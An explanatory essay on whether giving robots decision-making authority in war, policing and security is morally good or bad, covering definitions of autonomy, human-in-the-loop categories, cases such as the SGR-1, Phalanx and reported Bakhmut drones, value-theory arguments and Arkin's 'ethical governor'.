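# Is robot autonomy morally good or bad? The case for and against letting robots decide in war, policing and security

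## What does it mean to give a robot decision-making authority?

Armed forces, police, border agencies, guards and rescue services use robots to watch, search, carry, dig and, in some cases, attack. People controlled most earlier robots remotely. Newer ones can do part of the work on their own, and some weapons can find and strike a target on their own. Philosophers, lawyers, soldiers and diplomats have argued for about twenty years over whether to allow this. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a United Nations treaty on conventional weapons. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to open a path towards regulating them, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

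Some critics think a machine should never decide whether a person lives or dies, however accurate it becomes. Others object only to machines that make too many mistakes. Defenders expect robots to keep soldiers out of danger, react where people are too slow, and perhaps kill fewer bystanders than frightened or exhausted troops do. Much of the misunderstanding in this debate arises because engineers and philosophers use the words "autonomous" and "decide" differently.

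A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes what to do, and acts physically on the world. These functions need not be in one physical unit, as Christen, Burri and colleagues (2017) point out in *An Evaluation Schema for the Ethical Use of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a study for the Swiss defence ministry's technology centre. A home heating system divides them among sensors, a thermostat and pipes, while an air-defence battery uses a radar, a computer and a launcher.

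Christen and colleagues use "security sector" to mean the organisations that coerce behaviour or that protect and rescue people: armed forces, law enforcement, emergency services, and the private firms that work for them. The sector also includes border control and guarding. Unarmed robots in this sector can also cause harm, since a rescue robot strong enough to lift concrete can crush the person underneath it.

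### Two meanings of autonomy

When engineers call a robot autonomous, they mean only that it can carry out a function without human input while it does so. This capacity is called system autonomy. A toaster has a little of it, and a self-driving car has much more because its task is harder and its surroundings keep changing. Christen and colleagues list several such measures, including how long and how far a machine can work unattended and how vague its orders can be. None of them sets a natural threshold at which a machine becomes "really" autonomous.

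Moral autonomy is the capacity to govern oneself by reasons and be answerable for one's actions. Courts treat a sane adult differently from a small child because of this capacity. The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek city-states, which used it for their independence from Persia, and Enlightenment philosophers made self-government the basis of moral responsibility. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) puts weapons with anything like moral agency in a separate category and reports that none exist.

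Confusing the two meanings leads people to opposite mistakes. Someone who takes "autonomous weapon" to mean a thinking agent may conclude that such weapons are science fiction and that there is nothing yet to regulate. Someone who accepts that the weapons exist may suppose that blame for a wrongful killing passes from the commander to the machine. Neither conclusion follows from a weapon's ability to pick a target unaided.

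In 2017 Britain's defence ministry defined autonomous systems as those "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and declared in the same document that the country had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, judge that the ministry appears to have shaped the definition to suit the declaration. Under such a demanding definition, the declaration could be true even if Britain had weapons that could select and attack targets by themselves. The ministry has since softened its wording.

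The word "decide" causes similar trouble. Lundgren and Wood want it treated as settled that machines only execute processes and never make decisions in the sense that matters to ethics or law. That may be too hasty a philosophical conclusion, but it is a useful warning about language. Saying that a robot "decides" to fire need not mean more than that a computed result determines what happens next, with no further human choice.

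A robot can also be autonomous in some functions and not others, so the question "is this drone autonomous?" usually has no single answer. Military planners break an attack into six steps, each done by a person or a machine: find a possible target, fix its location, track it, target it (decide to attack it and with what), engage it (carry out the attack), and assess the result. A drone may be autonomous in navigation and identification but not in engagement. It might fly itself to an area, pick out a vehicle in its camera image and label it a probable tank, but be unable to release a weapon until a person presses a button.

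Which steps the machine performs matters as much as how many. Lundgren and Wood observe that software raises far fewer worries when it tracks a target that a person has already identified from their own understanding of the situation than when it finds the target and hands it to a person to track. In the second case, the person starts from the machine's suggestion and may never learn what it missed or got wrong.

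### Capacity and authority

Writers on military robots commonly sort them by the human's role in a "loop" of sensing, choosing and acting. With a person in the loop, the machine needs that person's approval for each action. With a person on the loop, the machine acts by itself while that person watches and can stop it. With people out of the loop, no one can intervene in time.

The difference between a human being "on" the loop and "out of" the loop is one of degree. *Warfare* gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area. A commander can turn the gun off, but if the gun needs one second to detect and shoot, and the commander needs four to notice and reach the switch, the switch can't save someone who has just walked into the area. *Warfare* therefore classes several defensive weapons as out of the loop even though people may be able to override them. The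 long dispute over "meaningful human control" is about how much human involvement is enough.

The loop categories also don't distinguish a machine's capacity from its decision-making authority. Capacity is what the machine can do, and decision-making authority is permission from people for its output to take effect without further human approval. South Korea's SGR-1, a sentry gun at the border with North Korea, had the capacity to kill unaided but not the authority. As Christen and colleagues described it in 2017, the gun could find and fire on people on foot by itself, but its designers had required an operator to consent before it fired at enemy soldiers.

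A rule against the capacity would prohibit the SGR-1 altogether, while a rule against the authority would allow it as long as the operator's consent was still required. Outsiders would find the second rule harder to check, because a weapon that waits for consent can look identical from across a border to one that doesn't need it. A commander might change the authority with a setting. Capacity is also less fixed than it was with older hardware. Gerald Mako notes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that a software update can now expand what a weapon does within a week of its purchase, while military institutions still write their rules as if the weapon stayed the same.

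A machine can have decision-making authority without a weapon or much intelligence. Christen and colleagues describe police speed cameras that measure a car's speed, compare it with the limit and record the number plate. A linked government computer then often prints the fine, which arrives by post. They also describe a network of microphones that locates gunfire and sends the location to nearby patrol cars, whose officers decide what to do. The camera is no more intelligent than the microphone network, but it has more authority because its output becomes a penalty without an officer's approval.

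People usually grant a robot decision-making authority only for certain targets, in a certain area, for a certain time. Israel's Iron Dome launches an interceptor if its sensors detect a projectile whose flight path matches that of a rocket or mortar shell heading for a residential area. No one has to approve the launch, although an operator may be able to abort it. Engineers and officers have already judged, in general terms, what should happen in every case that meets these conditions. Giving a robot decision-making authority means accepting such advance judgements for cases that nobody has yet seen, including ones the designers failed to imagine.

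### Three rules on the use of force

Three rules from the law and ethics of war are relevant to giving a robot decision-making authority. One of them, distinction, allows attacks to be aimed at combatants and military objects but never at civilians. A robot that classifies a farmer as a fighter has produced a false positive, and an attack on the farmer is what the rule exists to prevent.

Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. The harm an attacker expects to cause to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects to gain. This test does not compare the numbers of dead on each side. The attacker has to apply it using the information available before the attack.

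Necessity rules out force that serves no legitimate military purpose, even against lawful targets. Before attacking a truck full of ammunition parked beside a family's house, an attacker must judge whether the truck is a military object (distinction), whether destroying it would help to defeat the enemy (necessity), and whether the expected harm to the family would be excessive compared with the military benefit (proportionality). The first judgement may be a matter of recognising a shape, but the other two depend on the state of the battle and on what the truck is for.

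These rules bind the people who plan and order an attack, whatever machine they use. Police must follow human rights law, which is stricter about force and requires officers to try non-violent means first. It also uses the words "necessity" and "proportionality", but with more demanding meanings.

### Four weapons on the scale

The table places four weapons by what people do in each case and what they leave to the machine.

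| Weapon | Who or what picks the target | What a person can do before the strike | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | A person | Approve or refuse each shot | In the loop |
| Ship's close-in defence gun, on its automatic setting | The gun's computer, from preset conditions | Stop it, if there is time | On the loop, close to out |
| Drone that homes in on a chosen target | A person | Little or nothing once the link is lost | In the loop for the choice, out of it for the final approach |
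| Ten drones near Bakhmut, by their maker's account | Onboard software, within a set area | Nothing | Out of the loop |

A remotely piloted drone may fly itself home if it loses contact with its crew, but the crew controls the weapon, and that control can include refusing to fire. Christen and colleagues describe a US Air Force Predator pilot who watched an al-Qaeda leader in Afghanistan for three weeks in 2012. Each day the man collected a child from a field and put the child on his motorbike before going about his work, evidently as a shield. When the commander on the ground asked for a strike, the pilot asked why it had to be that day. The only answer was that the strike met the legal tests of distinction, proportionality and necessity. The pilot refused to shoot. Whether or not the refusal was wise, the pilot had the authority to make it even after being told that the strike was lawful.

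The US Navy's Phalanx gun defends ships against missiles and aircraft at close range. It can engage anything in the air whose flight matches preset conditions. A later version has an optional setting that requires the crew to confirm each target by eye before the gun fires. The crew can therefore be in the loop one day, approving each target, and on the loop the next, supervising with the power to intervene, without any change in the gun's capabilities.

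Homing drones are hard to classify. Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, describes drones that need a human to choose the target but can navigate alone, keep going when the enemy jams the radio link, and complete the strike. If a person chooses a truck as the target and children climb onto it after the link is lost, no one can call the drone back. A United Nations record of talks by governments' expert group makes a similar distinction between targets that the people behind an attack have determined themselves, such as a particular enemy formation, and a category of targets within which the weapon determines what to attack. A weapon working within such a category still fits the group's description of a lethal autonomous weapon.

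Ten drones used near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, decided for themselves what to attack, if the account of them is accurate. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, described the test to New Scientist in June 2026, about two years after it took place around the middle of 2024. By his account, ten quadcopters flew towards the front with a "Terminator mode" switched on and searched a defined area for targets. They sent back no video, and no one could call them off. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed". Drones with human pilots flew over afterwards and found that the dead and destroyed included "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

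There are reasons for caution about the test. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it, and Kokhanovskyy has an interest in the matter. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that the manufacturer wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the test. Because the drones transmitted nothing, the death count is based on what was visible from the later flights.

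Taken at face value, though, the account describes a clear case of drones having authority to attack without further approval. People chose the place and time and switched on the mode, which let the drones act on whatever the software found. The manufacturer's description also suggests that people distinguished civilians from combatants only when they drew the boundary. If the drones attacked everything they found, civilians' safety depended almost wholly on whether those people were right that no civilians were inside it.

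### Why the definitions differ

The most widely used definition of an autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human input once someone has activated it. The US Department of Defense uses this definition and explicitly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Lundgren and Wood call this the "standard" view and note that the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch also hold it, although both organizations disagree with the Department about much else. Lundgren and Wood object that the definition is too broad because, read strictly, it includes landmines, missiles that home in on radar stations, combat dogs, and perhaps a chatbot that picks out foreigners online and sends them propaganda.

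"Demanding" definitions add requirements, such as the understanding required by the old British one. In 2022 the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed another, which describes an artificial agent that can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal and may also be able to change the rules by which it does so. Lundgren and Wood object that no army could adequately test a weapon that rewrites itself in the field, so using it would be unlawful and the definition would settle the debate in advance. The objection is sound for definitions that require such learning, but it seems overstated for Taddeo and Blanchard's, because their definition makes rule-changing optional and almost any computer changes its internal states as it runs.

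People define autonomous weapons for different purposes. A ministry that wants to reassure the public gains from a narrow definition, while a body that wants no weapon to escape regulation gains from a broad one. Even single words can therefore be disputed. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the Geneva talks, lists the word "identify" among the most debated issues of one week in 2025. The chair's text had covered weapons that can "select and engage" a target. Adding "identify" narrows the definition, because a weapon must then perform all three tasks to count.

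The expert group's draft definition of December 2025, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), included the word "identify". It also closed an obvious loophole by stating that a weapon still counts even if an operator has set the parameters of its targets. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to United Nations (2026). In ICRC (2026), a working paper from a month earlier, the International Committee of the Red Cross called the definition in the draft report workable and urged governments not to narrow it. Lundgren and Wood still find the agreed wording too broad, because it covers weapons capable of engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life. A system that only shoots down missiles meets that test if the debris could fall on a town.

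They propose keeping a broad base definition and adding whatever details the purpose requires: how much autonomy, in which functions, and against people or objects. This works better for a moral question because the definition itself neither condemns nor excuses a weapon, and speakers have to specify which weapon they mean. The Phalanx would be described as a weapon that finds, selects and attacks missiles and aircraft, with a crew beside it that can stop it. The Bakhmut drones, by Kokhanovskyy's account, find, select and attack both people and vehicles, and no one can intervene.

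## Can autonomy be good or bad in itself?

Someone might object to the Bakhmut drones on the grounds that the software could not tell a soldier from a farmer. Someone else might object that software should not decide who dies, even if it recognises soldiers perfectly. Better sensors would resolve the first objection but not the second. Whether autonomy is bad in itself depends on whether the second objection is sound.

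Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, divides the debate the same way, into whether autonomous weapons would work better or worse than other weapons and whether something in their nature matters morally. Horowitz allows that their nature might count for them as well as against them.

### In itself, as a means, or on conditions

Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, separated two questions about value. The first is where a thing's value comes from. The value is intrinsic if the thing has it unconditionally, and extrinsic if it depends on something else. The second is whether people value the thing as an end, for its own sake, or as a means. Korsgaard argued that people confuse these questions when they treat "good in itself" and "good as a means" as the only two options, as they often do.

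Kant's view of happiness shows why the questions are separate. People want happiness for its own sake, but Kant thought it good only in someone with a good will, as Langton (2007) explains in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*. On this view, a torturer's contentment does not improve the world. Korsgaard's example is a mink coat, which people may want for its own sake, as they want travel or peace of mind, although nobody would care about coats if nobody felt the cold. Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, objects that if a coat's value derives from the value of other things, the coat can't be valuable for its own sake, and calls its value sentimental. Even if Tucker is right about coats, being valuable only under certain conditions is different from being valuable as a means.

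Langton adds a category that fits the debate about robots. A man who values his wedding ring for its link with his marriage values it for the sake of something else, but not for anything the ring brings about. Many critics of autonomous weapons make a claim of this form. They think autonomy becomes wrong because of its relation to a human life, when a machine settles whether someone dies, and that good effects don't remove the wrong. They don't object to autonomy as such. The US Air Force's C-17 transport plane could already fly entire missions on a pre-programmed system when Christen and colleagues wrote in 2017, and few people object to that. "Bad in itself" here means "bad apart from its effects", which is a weaker claim than "intrinsically bad" in Korsgaard's sense.

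Korsgaard also distinguishes the goodness of objects and purposes from the rightness of actions and policies. It is hard to see whom the SGR-1 sentry gun's capacity for autonomy wronged as long as an operator had to consent before it fired. Giving the gun authority to fire, however, is a human action that can be wrong. The moral question is therefore mainly about granting robots the authority to decide.

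### Neutral, wrong or obligatory

Some writers think autonomy is morally neutral and only its effects count. Christen and colleagues describe a group that treats even accountability as an empirical question and would judge actual systems only after finding out what harm and good they do. On this view, a commander choosing between a guided shell and an autonomous drone should ask only which will do less wrongful harm.

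Someone who judges autonomy only by its effects can still reject the slogan that technology is neutral and only its users are good or bad. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that technologies make some uses easier and therefore more frequent, so their design matters morally. More frequent use is itself an effect. An expert whom Christen and colleagues interviewed imagined someone linking a face-recognition network to a remotely piloted armed drone. Each might be acceptable alone, but together they could make the pilot's judgement practically meaningless. Anyone assessing the effects of building either system has to include the temptation to link them.

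Others hold that there is a pro tanto reason against letting machines make life-and-death decisions, meaning a reason that has weight but can be outweighed by others. If you break a promise to a friend to take an injured stranger to hospital, you do the right thing, but the promise still counted and you owe your friend an explanation. Similarly, a ship's crew might be right to let a gun shoot down a piloted aircraft on its own when no one could approve the shot in time, and still have to justify doing so.

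One argument for this view, from another interviewed expert, is that only humans can experience threat, risk and suffering, so a machine cannot know what it means to kill someone, and only humans should make lethal decisions. That conclusion is close to an absolute rule. The pro tanto version accepts the same reason against letting machines make lethal decisions but allows that other considerations could outweigh it.

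Christen and colleagues raise a difficulty for such arguments, which seem to allow a machine to call off an attack that fails some programmed moral limit. If the attack would have stopped an enemy from firing on civilians, calling it off may also be wrong. A defender of these arguments must then explain why we should trust the machine with one kind of wrong and not the other. They could reply that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, so a machine that wrongly holds fire does something less serious than one that wrongly shoots. This reply is respectable, but philosophers have disputed the principle behind it for decades.

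Defenders of robot autonomy start from the duty to prevent harm. If machines would kill fewer bystanders than soldiers do, as the roboticist Ronald Arkin hopes, then refusing to build them may itself be wrong. This argument treats autonomy as good as a means, not in itself, so the obligation lapses if a person with better equipment would do as well. Kant, as quoted by Langton, said that autonomy has "an unconditioned and incomparable worth", but he meant moral autonomy, and a drone does not have that worth just because it flies without a pilot.

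A person can accept both the reason against machine killing and the duty to use machines that save lives. They will think the duty sometimes outweighs the reason, and will disagree with others mostly about how often.

### Stakes and sensitivity

On another view, the value of autonomy depends on how badly a machine could affect people and how well it can take moral considerations into account. Christen and colleagues develop this view from *Moral machines* (Wallach and Allen, 2009), a book about building robots that can weigh right and wrong. Wallach and Allen place machines along two axes, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. Yale Scientific explains autonomy as what a technology has the power to do, and ethical sensitivity as the inputs it can use in deciding. A hammer has neither. A thermostat responds to temperature and can turn on a furnace, but it does not respond to anything of moral importance,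 such as whether someone in the house is ill.

Christen and colleagues take three kinds of agent from this scheme:

- **An ethical impact agent** affects people's lives without reasoning about those effects. Wallach mentions an example from the philosopher James Moor. Robots replaced human jockeys in camel races in the Arab world, which affected the jockeys' safety and livelihoods, though the robots took no account of either.
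- **An artificial ethical agent** reasons in some way about its moral impact. A weapon that checks an attack against programmed moral limits and can call it off would be one.
- **An artificial moral agent** would reason fully about the morality of what it does. In 2017 Christen and colleagues thought this was beyond the technology of the day and of the near future.

Christen and colleagues see danger when a robot with high autonomy and low ethical sensitivity operates where it can seriously affect people. A robot that maps an empty minefield needs little ethical sensitivity because no one is nearby to hurt, but the same robot would need a great deal if it carried a gun through a village. They therefore find strong arguments for autonomy where the moral impact is low, and deep problems where the impact is high and the robot's ethical sensitivity is low.

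One interviewee suggested three improvements, besides ethical reasoning, that could make a robot's autonomy more acceptable. People and machines could work towards a goal together, which would reduce the mental load on the people. Machines could become better at reading emotions and social situations. They could also learn to recognise when they need help, and call a centre where a person can give it. Suppose a patrol robot sees several men bending over someone on the ground. It might recognise that they are giving first aid, or at least that it can't tell and should ask a person.

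The study turns these ideas into a checklist for people who buy robots for armies, police and rescue services. Assessors rate a robot green, amber or red on each criterion, and a robot designed to harm has to meet extra criteria. No number of red ratings rules a robot out, but the more red and amber ratings it gets, the stronger the justification its buyers need. The ratings work as pro tanto reasons, although the study doesn't use the term.

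Horowitz also gives a graded answer, but sorts weapons by how much they leave for people to decide. A homing munition that a person launches with enough information about the target differs little, morally, from a bullet. A drone that patrols in search of insurgents raises more serious problems because it has to do more of the work of telling fighters from civilians. Horowitz worries most about a system that plans whole operations and perhaps decides whether to attack at all.

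The sensitivity axis has two weaknesses. Christen and colleagues count any system that reasons "in any way" about its moral impact as an artificial ethical agent, so a single rule against firing near hospitals might be enough to qualify. Sensitivity also does not make a system good. Software that can recognise a wounded soldier could help a weapon spare the wounded or hunt them, depending on what its designers and commanders decide.

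Christen and colleagues note in a footnote that low sensitivity could matter for two different reasons. Handing moral decisions to machines may be "morally risky", because machines miss important facts and so decide wrongly. Or it may be "intrinsically morally wrong", because only agents with ethical capacities and emotions should decide about life and death. The first reason amounts to sensible advice for people who judge actions only by their effects, while the second would rule out even a machine with flawless results.

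### Two strikes that differ in one respect

One way to find out whether autonomy matters in itself is to compare two cases that differ only in who or what decides. In the first, an officer studies images of a rocket launcher in an orchard, sees one enemy fighter beside it and nobody else, and approves a strike. A missile destroys the launcher and kills the fighter. In the second, software receives the same images, classifies them the same way and launches the same missile without anyone's approval, with the same result. Autonomy matters in itself if the machine's strike is morally worse, but seems not to, at least in this case, if the strikes are equally good or bad.

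The two strikes must have the same risk of error beforehand, as well as the same results. If the software had a one in ten chance of mistaking a farmer for a fighter, and the officer a one in a hundred chance, the machine's strike would be worse because it was more reckless, even though both happened to go well. The strikes should also be alike in how carefully people prepared them and in whether someone will answer for them afterwards.

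The cases can also be a poor match if the available alternatives differ. If the software attacked because the radio link was dead, no one could have approved the strike. If an officer was at the console but the commander had switched off the approval step to save trouble, many people would feel differently about the strike. They might be objecting to the commander's carelessness rather than the machine's role.

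Philosophers have used this method to debate whether killing is worse than letting die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives the standard example, which James Rachels published in 1975. A man drowns his young cousin in the bath. Another man goes to drown his cousin, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and lets him die. Rachels thought the two men behaved equally badly, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Scott Hill objected in 2018 that the cases don't match, because only the second man could choose between killing his cousin and merely letting him die. The case of the commander who bypasses an available officer has a similar mismatch.

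### Kagan's criticism of the test

Even a perfectly matched pair of cases may prove less than it seems to. The bathtub cases suggest that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter, but *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* describes another pair that suggests it does. In the first case, you are driving two injured people to hospital when you see a boulder rolling towards a trapped man. Your passengers would die if you stopped to save him, so you drive on. In the second, the boulder blocks the road, and you can get through only by pushing it onto the man. Driving on seems permissible, but pushing the boulder does not.

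Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, traced the contradiction to a hidden assumption in Rachels's argument that a factor that makes a moral difference in one case makes the same difference in every case. That would be true if the moral status of an act were a sum, with each factor adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Kagan asked why the factors should add up rather than, say, multiply.

Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters for robots. Let *h* be the wrongness of a strike that a person decides on. If having a machine decide always adds a fixed amount *m*, the machine's strike has wrongness *h* + *m*, and the difference will appear in any matched pair. But the added wrongness might instead depend on the number of people in danger, *n*, making the total *h* + *mn*. When a gun shoots down an unmanned missile over an empty sea, *n* is zero, so the two strikes are equally wrong. When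 one fighter is in the orchard, *n* is one and the machine's strike is worse by *m*. Someone who tested only the missile case would wrongly conclude that autonomy never matters.

The same factor can help in one setting and hurt in another. On Kant's view, happiness makes things better when the happy person is virtuous and worse when they are vicious. Likewise, removing human discretion might count in favour of a speed camera, which treats every driver alike, but count against a weapon.

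Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, thinks Kagan's target is only a crude form of addition, in which the value of two facts together is always the sum of their separate values: *v*(X and Y) = *v*(X) + *v*(Y). Since "X and X" is just X, this form implies that *v*(X) = 2*v*(X), which is true only if *v*(X) is zero, so everything would be worthless. Brown's repaired version avoids counting shared parts twice, and it is compatible with Kant's view of happiness. But it doesn't make Rachels's argument work, because it also allows happiness to make one life better and another worse. One pair of strikes therefore still can't show how much autonomy matters morally in every setting.

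First impressions may also miss real moral differences. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* quotes Richard Trammell's comparison with two wines that taste the same once both are mixed with green persimmon juice, though they are still different wines. The greed of the two men in the bathroom may similarly hide any other moral difference between them, and the horror of a violent death could do the same when people compare two strikes.

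Warren Quinn argued that how much justification an act needs is separate from how bad the act is when unjustified. You have a stronger right against strangers entering your home than against the police doing so, because the police can more easily have a good enough reason. Yet when the police break in without one, it is if anything worse than an ordinary burglary. Similarly, a machine's strike might need a stronger justification than an officer's, even if the two are equally bad when unjustified. To detect this, the test would have to vary the military benefit and check whether the officer's strike becomes acceptable at a lower benefit than the machine's.

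The test can still support limited conclusions. If the machine's strike on the orchard seems worse even after the cases are carefully matched, that is some evidence that autonomy matters in itself when a person's life is at stake. If it doesn't, that supports people who count only effects, but just in this one case. Either intuition needs an explanation, and critics usually explain theirs by appealing to dignity or respect for the person who dies.

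### Which objections would a perfect machine answer?

The same thought experiment can sort the main objections to autonomous robots into two kinds. Some are contingent, meaning they would no longer apply if the machine performed well enough. These support a standard that a machine must meet before anyone uses it. Others are objections in principle, which would apply even to a machine that performed perfectly, so they support a limit that no test result can lift.

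| Objection | If the machine performed perfectly | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| It will attack civilians by mistake | No mistakes, so the objection lapses | Contingent |
| Its learning software may behave unpredictably | Lapses, if people have good evidence of its reliability | Contingent |
| It will misjudge proportionality or miss a surrender | Lapses | Contingent |
| No one will be fairly to blame for a wrongful death | No wrongful deaths, so it lapses | Contingent |
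| Someone should answer for every killing, even a lawful one | Stands | In-principle |
| It makes leaders readier to use force | Stands, and may grow stronger | In-principle |
| A machine should not decide who dies | Stands | In-principle |

Responsibility appears twice because critics mean different things by it. A responsibility gap arises only when there is a wrongful harm, so a machine that never caused one would never create a gap. Critics who think every killing needs a person who made the decision and can answer for it would still object to a machine with a perfect record.

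The worry about leaders doesn't fit neatly into the table. Christen and colleagues describe how the danger shifts from soldiers to machines, so that politicians risk less by going to war and may do so more often. Better machines would make this worse, so the objection is in-principle by the definition. Yet it is entirely about effects, and someone who thinks autonomy is neutral in itself could make it just as strongly. It also depends on how governments behave, and a law requiring a parliament to approve each deployment might largely answer it without any change to the machine.

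## Would robots make fewer wrongful mistakes than people?

An autonomous weapon that attacks a farmer has made a mistake that a soldier could have made too. Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, predicted that robots could eventually fight more ethically than human soldiers. Arkin was writing around 2010, with US troops fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. The argument runs roughly as follows:

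1. Soldiers commit wrongs in war, often out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge.
2. A robot has none of these emotions.
3. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire until it has identified its target, even if the enemy destroys it in the meantime.
4. Robots will have better sensors than people, and will combine information from more sources in less time.
5. Robots could therefore come to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and fewer civilians would die.

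*Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2009), a paper sponsored by the US Navy, makes much the same case and adds fatigue and low morale to the causes of misconduct.

Arkin also expects robots to avoid some errors of judgement. He thinks they need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe and neglect whatever contradicts it. This is one partial explanation for why the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A crew that expects an attack may go on treating an airliner as an attacker.

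The third premise holds only when the robot has no one else to protect. A robot guarding a convoy can't wait indefinitely for a better look at an approaching car, because the soldiers in the convoy might die. A commander may also want the robot to shoot early because it is expensive or the mission is urgent.

The second premise leaves out the killing that emotions prevent. Arkin cites a US Army study of the Second World War in which only 15% of 400 men fired at enemy positions during an engagement, though 80% had the chance. Historians have since questioned that figure, and Arkin presents it as a sign of how hard it is to train soldiers to fight. But if many soldiers are reluctant to kill, their reluctance probably spares some people who should not die. A robot without emotions would lack this reluctance as well as the anger.

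Emotion also doesn't explain all killing of civilians. Arkin's list of motives includes looting, punishing a population, and killing as a strategy. Arkin correctly answers that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence, but a government that has decided to punish a village can send robots to do it, and they won't refuse unless someone has programmed them to.

### The survey of troops in Iraq

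Arkin's main evidence about soldiers comes from a US Army mental health team, which anonymously surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq in the late summer and autumn of 2006. Harben (2007) explained in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* that commanders there had asked the team to examine ethical conduct for the first time, so that the military could improve its training.

Arkin reports that about 10% of the troops surveyed said they had unnecessarily damaged Iraqi property, or hit or kicked a noncombatant. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17% of the troops thought they should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Well over a third would have allowed torture to save a comrade or to get important information.

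The results fit the premise about emotion. Very angry troops were about twice as likely as calmer ones to mistreat noncombatants, and those who had lost a member of their team reported more violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported that soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems were twice as likely to hit or kick a noncombatant. But combat itself may explain much of this. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) studied one brigade in Iraq and found that post-traumatic stress did not significantly predict misconduct after accounting for each soldier's combat experience.

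The published figures don't quite agree. Warner and colleagues report from the same 2006 survey that 13% of soldiers had damaged property needlessly and 6% had hit or kicked someone. They also report that 44% would turn in a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant, whereas Arkin's figures imply 55%. On either figure, many soldiers might keep quiet. Arkin suggests that robots working alongside soldiers could report what they see, but a robot with a camera could do this without authority to fire.

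Attitudes do not reliably predict conduct. In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, an official said that the troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them. But one in ten reported mistreating someone, which is hard to reconcile with the official's claim, though the claim may be true of many of the others.

A more serious limitation is that the misconduct figures don't include a rate of wrongful killing, which is needed for a comparison with armed robots. They cover insults, property damage, blows and breaches of the rules of engagement. Replacing soldiers with flying drones would end the blows whether or not the drones killed fewer civilians.

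Another study of US soldiers, *Association Between Responsibility for the Death of Others and Postdeployment Mental Health*, does cover killing. Of 937 soldiers who said they had been responsible for a death on an earlier deployment, 294 (31%) said a noncombatant had died. On the deployment the study followed, 80 of 1,057 (8%) said so. These are shares of soldiers, not of attacks, and some of the deaths may have been lawful, so neither figure is an error rate. The difference does suggest that the human record varies a great deal between deployments.

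### A veto built into the machine

A robot without anger can still break the law, so Arkin's laboratory designed an "ethical governor" with support from the US Army's research office. The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon, and it works in five steps:

1. The robot's main software proposes an attack, and the governor holds the command back.
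2. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital". Each identification carries a measure of certainty, which must reach a threshold that people set before the mission.
3. The governor compares these statements with a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the orders for the mission. If even one prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
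4. It checks whether any order requires an attack on this kind of target. If none does, it blocks the attack.
5. It tries different weapons and release points, looking for a combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings. The more important the target, the more harm it accepts. If no combination is acceptable, it blocks the attack.

Arkin's team tested a prototype of the governor in a computer simulation. In one scenario, a drone's software proposed an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked it because a cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another, the drone found an enemy convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a stationary taxi. The governor rejected release points that would have damaged either building. It selected a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but could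 kill the people in the taxi.

The developers had in effect decided beforehand what would happen to the taxi by writing a table of how much harm each level of military importance would justify. The values were invented, and the governor applied them. Whether any table can replace moral judgement about proportionality is a separate question from whether the machine recognises what is in front of it.

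The governor depends on accurate identification, which its developers described as a major assumption of their work. Suppose the threshold is 95% and the recognition software labels a farmer as a fighter with 98% certainty. The governor won't apply the rules against attacking civilians, because the software has not labelled him as one. It can stop an attack on someone the software has labelled as protected, but it can't detect that a label is wrong.

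### Hitting the target and choosing it

A weapon can hit its chosen target and still kill the wrong person. Claims about accuracy may therefore refer to how often a weapon hits its chosen target or how often that target is lawful.

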